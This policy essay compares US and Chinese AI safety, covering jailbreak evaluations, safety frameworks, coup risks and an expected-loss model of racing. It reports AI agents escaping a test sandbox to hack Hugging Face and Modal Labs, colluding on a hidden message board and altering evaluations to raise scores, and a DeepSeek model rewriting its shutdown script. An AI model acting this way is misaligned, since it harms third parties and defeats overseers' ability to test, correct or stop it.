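The most quoted comparison is CAISI's 2025 evaluation of three DeepSeek models. It used a common jailbreak, a prompt written to get round a model's refusals. With the jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model, R1-0528, complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. Agents built on R1-0528 were also 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions designed to divert them from the user's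 task.

CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the results to call relying on foreign AI "dangerous and shortsighted". But anyone can download DeepSeek's models and repeat such tests, and a later one found much the same weakness. In *Security Stress Test*, published in May 2026, the research organisation FAR.AI reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro refused every harmful request that testers made directly, but that low-skilled attackers got round its safeguards in 98% to 100% of attempts. One public jailbreak written for the previous model still worked unchanged.

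Nexairi's *What is model distillation and why does it matter for AI safety?* describes a related test of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in April. The model was about as capable as GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 at work with both peaceful and harmful uses, but it refused significantly fewer requests connected with weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic cites this as an independent assessment, although some of the researchers came from its own fellowship programme.

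Z.ai's GLM-5.2, from June, was better in some respects. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) found that the model refused most malicious questions about hacking, even with a public jailbreak, and that no publicly available attack could hijack it. But when testers asked it to build software attacks as an agent, without saying that the purpose was malicious, it never refused. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models, but much more often than American ones.

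NIST reported in July that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting cyberattacks either. It completed a simulated attack on a small company network in 1 of 10 attempts, while the best closed models succeeded in 6 or 7. The testers had switched off the American models' outer safeguards to see what the models could do, but ordinary customers can't switch them off. A criminal might therefore find the Chinese model more useful, even though it is less capable.

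American safeguards are better than Chinese ones, but people can still break them. Britain's AI Security Institute has found weaknesses in every system it has tested, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. Its experts needed 40 times as much effort to jailbreak one of two models released six months apart as the other, at least for some kinds of request. Safeguards can therefore differ greatly even between models from the same country.

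Much of the gap exists because Chinese companies publish their models' weights. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, without any filters that Z.ai might add to its online service, whereas the American models had their filters on. This is a fair test of an open-weight model, because anyone can run one without filters, but it may understate how well Z.ai protects its online service. People who have the weights can also remove a model's refusals, so better refusals will do little to stop a skilled attacker as long as Chinese companies keep publishing weights.

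Open weights also make loss of control harder to deal with, since nobody can shut down every downloaded copy of a misbehaving model. But outsiders can study an open model for as long as they like, while the public knows only what OpenAI, Anthropic and their chosen evaluators disclose about the models inside those companies.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

The worst known failure of control happened at an American company, OpenAI, which revealed on 21 July 2026 that its agents had escaped from a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two other companies, Hugging Face and Modal Labs. Nobody had asked the agents to do this. Axios reported that they were trying to raise their score on a cybersecurity test.

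METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. Amodei described them as a "fanatically devoted collective" whose members sacrificed themselves for the group.

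Two days before the disclosure, five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026). This episode did less damage to outsiders, but it may be more worrying for advanced AI, because a model that can alter its own tests could hide from its developer how dangerous it is.

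Refusing malicious requests would not have prevented any of this, because no user made one. The Future of Life Institute had just ranked OpenAI first of nine companies for risk assessment, using evidence that ended several weeks before the attack. California sued OpenAI in November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, November 2026).

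Amodei wrote that similar but less severe incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, which has published its own investigation. In *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?*, the Bloomberg columnist Catherine Thorbecke (2026) discusses a case in which the Chinese model Kimi K3 breached a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software safely.

More of the known incidents are American, but that is weak evidence that American companies have less control. They have the most capable agents and the compute to run more of them, and they have disclosed several of their own failures. California also requires large developers to report critical incidents. In China, the standards committee TC260 has issued guidelines on responding to AI emergencies, but they mention frontier risks only briefly, according to *AI Safety in China #23*, a newsletter issue from the Beijing-based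 safety organisation Concordia AI. A Chinese company might have had a similar incident that nobody outside the company heard about.

### Keeping control of the model

No company has a good plan for loss of control. In the Future of Life Institute's index the highest grade for existential safety was a D+, and reviewers called the industry's efforts "entirely inadequate". *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that the measures companies propose against loss of control are mostly ideas for future research. Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would accept, and most scored near zero on committing to look for risks that nobody has identified yet, which arguably once included a swarm of agents organising on a message board.

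American companies have done more of the relevant work, though. The institute credited Anthropic with strong tests for scheming (a model hiding bad aims from its developers), misalignment and the ability to do AI research. Google DeepMind had extended its framework to cover misalignment and internal use of its models. The institute advised OpenAI to assess the risks of using a new model internally before staff use it widely, rather than afterwards. This gap is serious because a company that automates its research will rely on its newest model long before releasing it to the public.

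Alibaba disclosed more than other Chinese companies about its models' tendency to misbehave, and Z.ai had taken some precautions for internal use. But the institute thought Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek mostly waited for the government to tell them what to do. It described this as a strategy of "complete passivity" for highly advanced AI.

Concordia AI provides a useful check on American sources, since it has no obvious reason to flatter American companies. For its first monitoring report, summarised in *10 key insights from the frontier AI risk monitoring*, it tracked models from 15 developers in 2025. It found that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had stayed at low risk, while the risk from DeepSeek's and Alibaba's had risen and then fallen. The next report, listed in Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China*, was headed "Misuse Safeguards Improve while Loss-of-control Safety Stagnates". In August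 2026 Concordia AI reported that its risk indices had risen severalfold.

In late November Concordia tested whether a DeepSeek model would let people shut it down. The model tried to rewrite its shutdown script in 40% of cases without the provider's guardrails and 12% with them, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). Even 12% is far too high for a system that does important work unsupervised. Researchers would need to run the same test on the best American models to know whether they are any better.

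### What has changed in China

A week later, on 3 December, DeepSeek published its first policy on catastrophic risks. It covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026). The journalist 刘 (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, describes how it works. In each area of risk, DeepSeek compares a new model with those of other companies and places it in one of three tiers:

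- L1 models are less capable than the best open-weight model, and DeepSeek can publish their weights after the usual safety tests.
- L2 models match or beat the best open-weight model but not the best closed ones. They need further analysis, stricter safeguards and approval from an ethics committee of at least seven people.
- L3 models match or beat the best closed models. DeepSeek will publish their weights only if tests show that a comfortable safety margin remains.

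Before publishing a model, DeepSeek will test it the way other people will run it, without the filters of its online service. This is an improvement on having no framework, one of the institute's main complaints in July.

A weakness of the tiers is that they depend on what other companies have released. A model that matches the best closed models is in L3 today, but if a competitor published the weights of a stronger one next month, the same model would drop to L1. This is defensible for misuse, since a criminal who can already download a better model gains little from another. It makes much less sense for loss of control, because a model that resists being shut down is dangerous however many stronger models are already available.

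Other Chinese companies have also acted on safety. In September and October, Concordia's newsletter reported that Z.ai was releasing GLM-5.3 in stages, that ByteDance had a new safety department, and that Moonshot had curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks. According to Tsinghua CISS, a Chinese university research centre, DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng and Z.ai's co-founder Tang Jie have both stressed safety testing when discussing human-level AI. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, thinks it is becoming harder for China's AI industry to treat safety as a minor concern.

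The government has also become more concerned. *AI Safety in China #24* reported that a major state-affiliated think tank had ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. The same think tank found that most coding models lacked adequate safeguards against misuse for hacking. In February 2026 another state-backed body added frontier risks to its safety benchmark, and TC260 set up a working group on AI safety, according to *AI Safety in China #26*. By September China's AI regulator was warning about loss of control, and a new version of the national AI Safety Governance Framework warned that AI might show a "self-accelerating trend". The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers described.

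None of this is binding law. Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* explains that, since issuing its rules on generative AI, the regulator has preferred to exert influence through yearly updates to the framework. But Chinese companies have more reason than American ones to follow non-binding official guidance. If Beijing became seriously worried, it could probably make Chinese companies change their practices faster than Congress could make American companies change theirs.

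### Who would stop

The most important safety practice may be the willingness to stop when tests go badly. The institute found that the American companies Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause on their own if their models came close to a dangerous threshold. Their newer calls for a pause apply only if several companies in several countries, including China, stop together on terms outsiders can verify. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) observed that voluntary commitments were eroding before governments had a durable replacement.

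Later in the year, the companies acted better than they had promised to. Altman said the July break-in forced OpenAI to pause its model training. In November, 刘 reports, OpenAI confirmed that it had paused internal training to meet its safety standards, and Anthropic postponed the first stage of training its next model from November to January to improve its safeguards. If that delays the model by two months, Anthropic gives up a quarter to a half of a 4-to-8-month lead. The United States loses less if OpenAI or Google keeps training.

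DeepSeek's policy commits it to not releasing a model whose risks are unacceptable. The commitment covers only release, but a model could escape control inside the company before anyone has decided whether to release it. No leading Chinese developer is publicly known to have halted training for safety reasons. One may have done so in secret, and Chinese developers have had less reason to stop because their models have been less capable.

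### How much the difference matters

If American companies are somewhat safer than Chinese ones, a rule that slows the American companies down makes their AI safer but also makes a less safe Chinese AI more likely to come first. An example with invented numbers shows how to compare these two effects.

Suppose an American company that reached advanced AI first would have a 10% chance of losing control of it, and a Chinese company 20%. If the US has a 90% chance of being first, the overall risk is 0.9 × 10% + 0.1 × 20% = 11%. Now suppose a testing law lowers the US's chance of being first to 75%. The Chinese part of the risk rises from 2% to 5%, so the law reduces the overall risk only if it brings the American company's chance of losing control below 8%. If Chinese companies also had a 10% chance of losing control, any reduction in the American figure would lower the overall risk.

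The published evidence supports the view that American developers are much better than Chinese developers at preventing misuse of their models. It also supports a smaller, much less certain American lead in preventing loss of control. Someone who estimates that Chinese developers are several times more likely than American ones to lose control of a model is probably extrapolating from jailbreak tests. The gap would narrow if a Chinese company adopted better methods from abroad, which is a reason for American companies to publish their safety research even while they keep other methods secret.

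### What competition does to safety

A company's risk, which the example treats as fixed, may rise when a rival is close. In the race models, a leader with a narrow lead cuts its precautions to stay ahead. Anthropic likewise expects a neck-and-neck race between American and Chinese labs to push companies into releasing models without prudent testing and to make governments reluctant to regulate. This argument serves Anthropic's commercial interest, but the prediction about governments fits what Bessent and Johnson said in September.

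Some evidence suggests that companies have already given way to such pressure. Several of the weakened pledges now depend explicitly on what competitors do. The 1,200 employees who signed the July statement also blamed competition for the labs' inability to slow down alone. The timing also fits, since many leading companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul in May 2024, when the American lead on Epoch AI's index was longest, and retreated as that lead shrank.

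But the promises were also easy to keep in 2024, when no model came near a dangerous threshold. Companies might have backed out once they became hard to keep, even with China far behind. And the pauses of late 2026 came when the lead was about as short as it has ever been. A serious accident seems to have influenced OpenAI more than the distance to its nearest Chinese rival did. The index also doesn't support the idea that a comfortable position makes a company careful. Its best grades went to the companies under the most pressure at the front and its worst to companies behind them, though this may be because the leaders have more money to spend on safety.

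It is also unclear how much of the pressure to race comes from China. Thorbecke (2026) argues in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* that American companies cite China as their reason for racing but face the strongest pressure from one another. This is plausible because OpenAI can lose customers to Anthropic within days of a new release, and both have models that no Chinese company has matched.

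If she is right, a national law could make American companies more careful even as it shortened their lead over China, because it would bind them all. Rules already seem to have made companies modestly more careful. As the American and European deadlines approached, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI all published fuller safety frameworks, although the institute's reviewers thought these still had "weak teeth". The benefit would shrink if the law delayed American companies so much that a Chinese rival caught up, because they would then fear that rival most, and the law wouldn't bind it.

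## Whose values the first advanced AI would serve

If the first company to build advanced AI loses control of it, the company's nationality will hardly matter, because an AI that nobody can stop threatens people in every country. If the company keeps control, the AI will serve whoever gives it orders, and it could matter a great deal whether those people are in Washington, Beijing or a company boardroom. A government deciding whether to risk coming second has to weigh both the danger that nobody will control the AI and the danger that the wrong people will.

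Rendall and colleagues illustrate loss of control with a comparison by the physicist Stephen Hawking. Someone who floods an anthill to build a hydroelectric dam has nothing against ants and just wants the electricity. A superintelligent AI could harm people in the same way, by using resources they need, no matter which country built it.

The model by Roussel and colleagues includes two separate harms. An uncontrolled superintelligence harms both countries, whichever of them builds it, but subordination to the winner harms only the loser. A model with a single harm couldn't describe a government that fears an uncontrolled AI more than one controlled by the other country.

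### The case that a Chinese lead would be much worse

Anthropic argued in May that a Chinese Communist Party lead in AI is among the greatest threats to a good outcome. Authoritarian governments have always needed people to watch, arrest and punish others, which has limited how much they can repress. Powerful AI could do much of that work. In Xinjiang, in western China, security agencies already combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. Better AI would make such a system cheaper and more thorough. China also already exports surveillance technology that helps other autocrats stifle dissent.

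Leopold Aschenbrenner made an early version of this argument in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He wrote that authoritarian rulers could use superintelligence to conquer the world and "enforce total control internally". Some dictators have fallen because soldiers refused to fire on a crowd or officials changed sides. A ruler whose army and police were machines might never face such disobedience, so the harm could last indefinitely.

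According to Anthropic, the Chinese armed forces already use DeepSeek's models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles and to support cyberattacks, and a government with a more capable model could deploy it within weeks. Amodei agreed with Bessent in September that a Chinese lead would pose "grave danger". He expected Chinese projects to take alignment risks that American companies were avoiding. Even if those risks did no harm, he wrote, the projects could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

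Anthropic's most concrete example is its own model, Claude Mythos Preview. Partners with early access used it for defence, and the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese Communist Party could have used it to break further into American infrastructure before anyone repaired the flaws.

Anthropic also expects the leading country to set the rules and norms for AI. This part of its case is weaker, because the European Union already makes rules for foreign AI companies without leading in AI, and China might gain influence over norms by selling cheap models even if the US reached advanced AI first.

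### From a lead to domination

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, calls Amodei's claim about China "more asserted than demonstrated". He agrees that the US can't simply stop while China carries on, and that democracies need drones and cyber defences that match China's. But he objects that "lead" could refer to models, robots, factories or cyber defence, and different countries could lead in each. A country whose models score well on tests still has to find the minerals for drones, make the parts, and train and supply the units that will use them.

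He would ask whether the advantage works outside a test, whether the other side has countermeasures, whether an army can deploy it at scale, and whether it will outlast the next model release. These are good questions, but the answers won't always reassure Americans. China has the larger manufacturing sector, so it might turn a small lead in AI into a large number of drones faster than the US could.

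Cyberattacks don't need new factories, so the case for military danger is stronger for hacking than for conquest by drone. Bauschard's view of cyberattacks is close to Anthropic's. He says China would gain a serious strategic advantage if it could attack American weapons and infrastructure with a system that American defences couldn't detect, counter or recover from.

Bauschard also sees a contradiction in Amodei's essay, because Amodei warns that AI could escape human control but then assumes that China's AI would obey China. I don't think the objection succeeds.

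Amodei first considers that China's projects might lose control of their AI, then that they might keep control and use it against democracies. But the more likely someone thinks loss of control is, the less weight they should give to the second possibility.

A large American lead could also provoke the kind of war that Rendall and colleagues warn about. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) think that China might use force if the US were clearly on its way to overwhelming military superiority. This risk of war counts against an American win when comparing it with a Chinese one.

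### Power inside the winning country

Anthropic's point about human enforcers applies to every government. An American president who wanted to stay in office illegally would also need soldiers and officials to cooperate, and many of them might refuse. If AI did their jobs, the president would need far fewer people to agree.

Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue against racing to superintelligence because of who would control it. People who want the US to race assume that the first superintelligence would overpower any foreign army. If so, the few people who controlled it would also have a decisive advantage over the rest of the US, and could carry out a coup. They argue that a race would increase this risk, because the project would have to be quick and secret, with little public oversight.

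People who favour racing could answer that an advantage over China might be worth having even if it weren't decisive, and that several American companies would probably have similar systems and could check one another. That is a fair answer if the lead is modest, but it is less convincing from anyone who justifies racing by saying that the winner will take everything.

Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* considers AI that surpasses top human experts at skills such as weapons development, strategic planning and hacking. It thinks the likeliest plotters are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of frontier AI projects, even in established democracies. It lists three ways in which AI would help them:

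- Leaders could replace their staff with AI workers loyal only to them.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into an AI system that others trust.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the most dangerous capabilities.

A company could also gain this kind of power without planning to. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) describes how a company's internal models might give it intelligence analysis and cyberweapons of the kind only states have had, without the checks democracies put on states. A government might then come to depend on the company for critical operations.

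Limiting a company's AI releases but not its internal use would widen the gap between what insiders and everyone else can do, as would a secret national project. Rules that let outsiders see how a company uses its best models would make a coup harder and wouldn't have to slow research much.

Amodei accepts that democracies could abuse AI. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* reports that in a January essay he drew absolute red lines against domestic mass surveillance and propaganda. He also worried that autonomous weapons would leave too few "fingers on the button". But the essay doesn't bind governments, and a country that rejected binding rules to win the race would have less protection if its own leaders tried to cross these lines.

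### How much worse a Chinese win would be

Either country could abuse advanced AI, so which one reaches it first matters only to the extent that the outcomes would differ. Tomás B. (2025), in *Why Should I Assume CCP AGI is Worse Than USG AGI?*, asked readers of the forum LessWrong to justify the common assumption that the Chinese Communist Party (CCP) would make worse use of AI than the US government. Some pointed to American courts, newspapers and voters. One argued that the world would be less likely to hear about an AI accident in China, citing China's suppression of information about the origins of COVID. Others replied that the top American companies also publish little about their work, or that China might share the wealth from AI more equally.

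Elections are perhaps the best reason to prefer the US, since Americans can vote out leaders whose use of AI they dislike. But this requires AI to develop slowly enough for an election to come in time. If a government could entrench itself within a year of getting advanced AI, voters might have no chance to remove it.

Freedom of speech is another reason. In an older exchange started by the forum user DMMF, a commenter asked whether people on a Chinese forum could openly suggest that the US might be the better steward of AI. Someone who had taught at a Chinese university replied that the list of censored topics was short, and expected people there to be free to discuss AI risk. But the list included criticism of the party and of Xi, which people would need to voice if their government were misusing AI.

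*How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that an American lead would be better, but that a Chinese one would probably be less terrible than many people assume. It suggests that average welfare might be fairly high, partly because a government that nobody can overthrow has less reason to police what people say, though it concedes that secure authoritarian governments have rarely relaxed their control. Its main concern is the loss of moral progress and of competing ideas. It attributes this risk to China's system of government rather than its culture, since Taiwan shares much of the culture and is a liberal democracy. The essay judges outcomes mostly by welfare, and acknowledges that a reader who values democracy or human rights for their own sake would think a Chinese win considerably worse.

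People also mean different things when they call a Chinese win worse. In the LessWrong thread *Why is it worse for x risk for China to win the AI race?*, one commenter attributed roughly two fifths of the difference to a higher risk of AI taking over, and the rest to a worse future if people stayed in control. Better safety methods in China could reduce the first part but not the second. The person who started the thread doubted even the first part, because a government may have to shut down a popular and profitable AI project, and it wasn't obvious that the US would be more willing. A party that tolerates no rival power might act faster, if its officials dared to report the problem.

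### Weighing a safer leader against a likelier rival

A simple calculation, not taken from any published source, can combine these two dangers with the chance that a rule changes which country gets there first. It measures losses on a scale where 0 is a good outcome and 1 is as bad as losing control of advanced AI. In this calculation, the US is the leader and China is the rival.

- q is the chance that the rival is first without the rule.
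- u is the amount by which the rule raises that chance.
- A is the expected loss if the leader is first without the rule.
- f is the amount by which the rule lowers A.
- B is the expected loss if the rival is first.

Without the rule, the total expected loss is (1 − q) × A + q × B. With it, the total is (1 − q − u) × (A − f) + (q + u) × B. The rule reduces the total if

(1 − q − u) × f > u × (B − A)

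The left side is the benefit of a safer leader, which applies only if the leader still comes first. The right side is the harm from making the rival more likely to win.

Suppose q = 0.10, u = 0.05, A = 0.20 and f = 0.04. The left side is 0.85 × 0.04 = 0.034. If B = 0.30, the right side is 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005, so the rule is clearly worth having. If B = 1, the right side is 0.05 × 0.80 = 0.040, and the rule does more harm than good. Two people could therefore agree on every forecast about the race and on how much the rule improves safety, but disagree about the rule because they disagree about B.

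The two sides are equal when B = 0.88. If a Chinese developer had a 20% chance of losing control of its AI, B would reach 0.88 only if a world with a controlled Chinese AI were about 85% as bad as a world with an uncontrolled one (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.85 = 0.88). Someone who thinks the world with a controlled Chinese AI would be half as bad should put B at 0.6 and support the rule.

People have long disagreed about how bad it would be to live under an enemy. Katzke and Futerman quote the physicist Arthur Compton, who thought it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk that the first atomic test would destroy the atmosphere and end humanity. The Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" expressed the opposite view. B is well below 1 by Compton's reasoning, unless the rival is very likely to lose control, but it could be above 1 by the slogan's.

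Katzke and Futerman also show how a government that cares only about its own survival might reason. It thinks it has a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and that China has a 20% chance of building it if the US doesn't. If Chinese dominance is as bad as losing control, the government goes ahead, because 10% is less than 20%. But if China would have a 20% chance of losing control, and Chinese dominance is only a quarter as bad as losing control, the expected loss from holding back is 0.2 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25) = 0.08. This is less than 0.10, so the government should hold back.

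### How much safety a rule has to buy

The other number in dispute is f. The table shows how much of the leader's expected loss a rule has to remove to be worthwhile, with q = 0.10 and A = 0.20 as before.

| Rise in the chance that the rival is first | B = 0.3 | B = 0.6 | B = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percentage point | 0.6% | 2% | 4% |
| 5 percentage points | 3% | 12% | 24% |
| 30 percentage points | 25% | 100% | Impossible |

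A rule that barely affects the race is worth having even if it achieves very little, whatever someone thinks of the Chinese government. A long pause by the US alone might raise China's chance of getting there first by 30 percentage points. To be worthwhile, the pause would have to remove a quarter of the American risk even if a Chinese win were only slightly worse than an American one, and all of that risk if B = 0.6.

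Nobody has measured how much any rule reduces the chance of losing control of AI. Amodei and Lifland disagree about how much an extra year or two would help. If Lifland is right that a year or two is far too short, a one-year pause might use up the American lead and lower A only slightly. A rule could also lower A by making abuse of power in the US less likely, an effect that people who think only about loss of control tend to leave out.

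The difference between B and A also depends on how hard advanced AI is to control. Suppose a controlled American AI would do no harm and a controlled Chinese one would be half as bad as loss of control. If developers in both countries had a 20% chance of losing control, A would be 0.2 and B would be 0.6. With a 90% chance, A would be 0.9 and B would be 0.95, so it would hardly matter who was first. People who are very pessimistic about controlling AI can therefore think as badly of the Chinese government as Bessent does and still see little reason to race.

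Many rules would shorten the American lead without changing which country gets there first. A commenter in both LessWrong threads wrote that the realistic choice is often between China getting human-level AI 6 to 12 months after the US and getting it 3 to 6 months after. For such a rule, u is close to 0. The shorter lead could still do harm by leaving the US less time to be careful or prepare its defences, and that harm would reduce f.

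If China accepted the same limits and both countries kept them, u could also be close to 0, and B would probably fall along with A. Katzke and Futerman think both governments would prefer this to a race. In their example, each country gets a payoff of 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Neither gains by breaking the agreement if it trusts the other to keep it. But a government that valued sole control of superintelligence at more than 10 would break it, so the agreement depends on each side believing that winning alone would be dangerous for the winner too.
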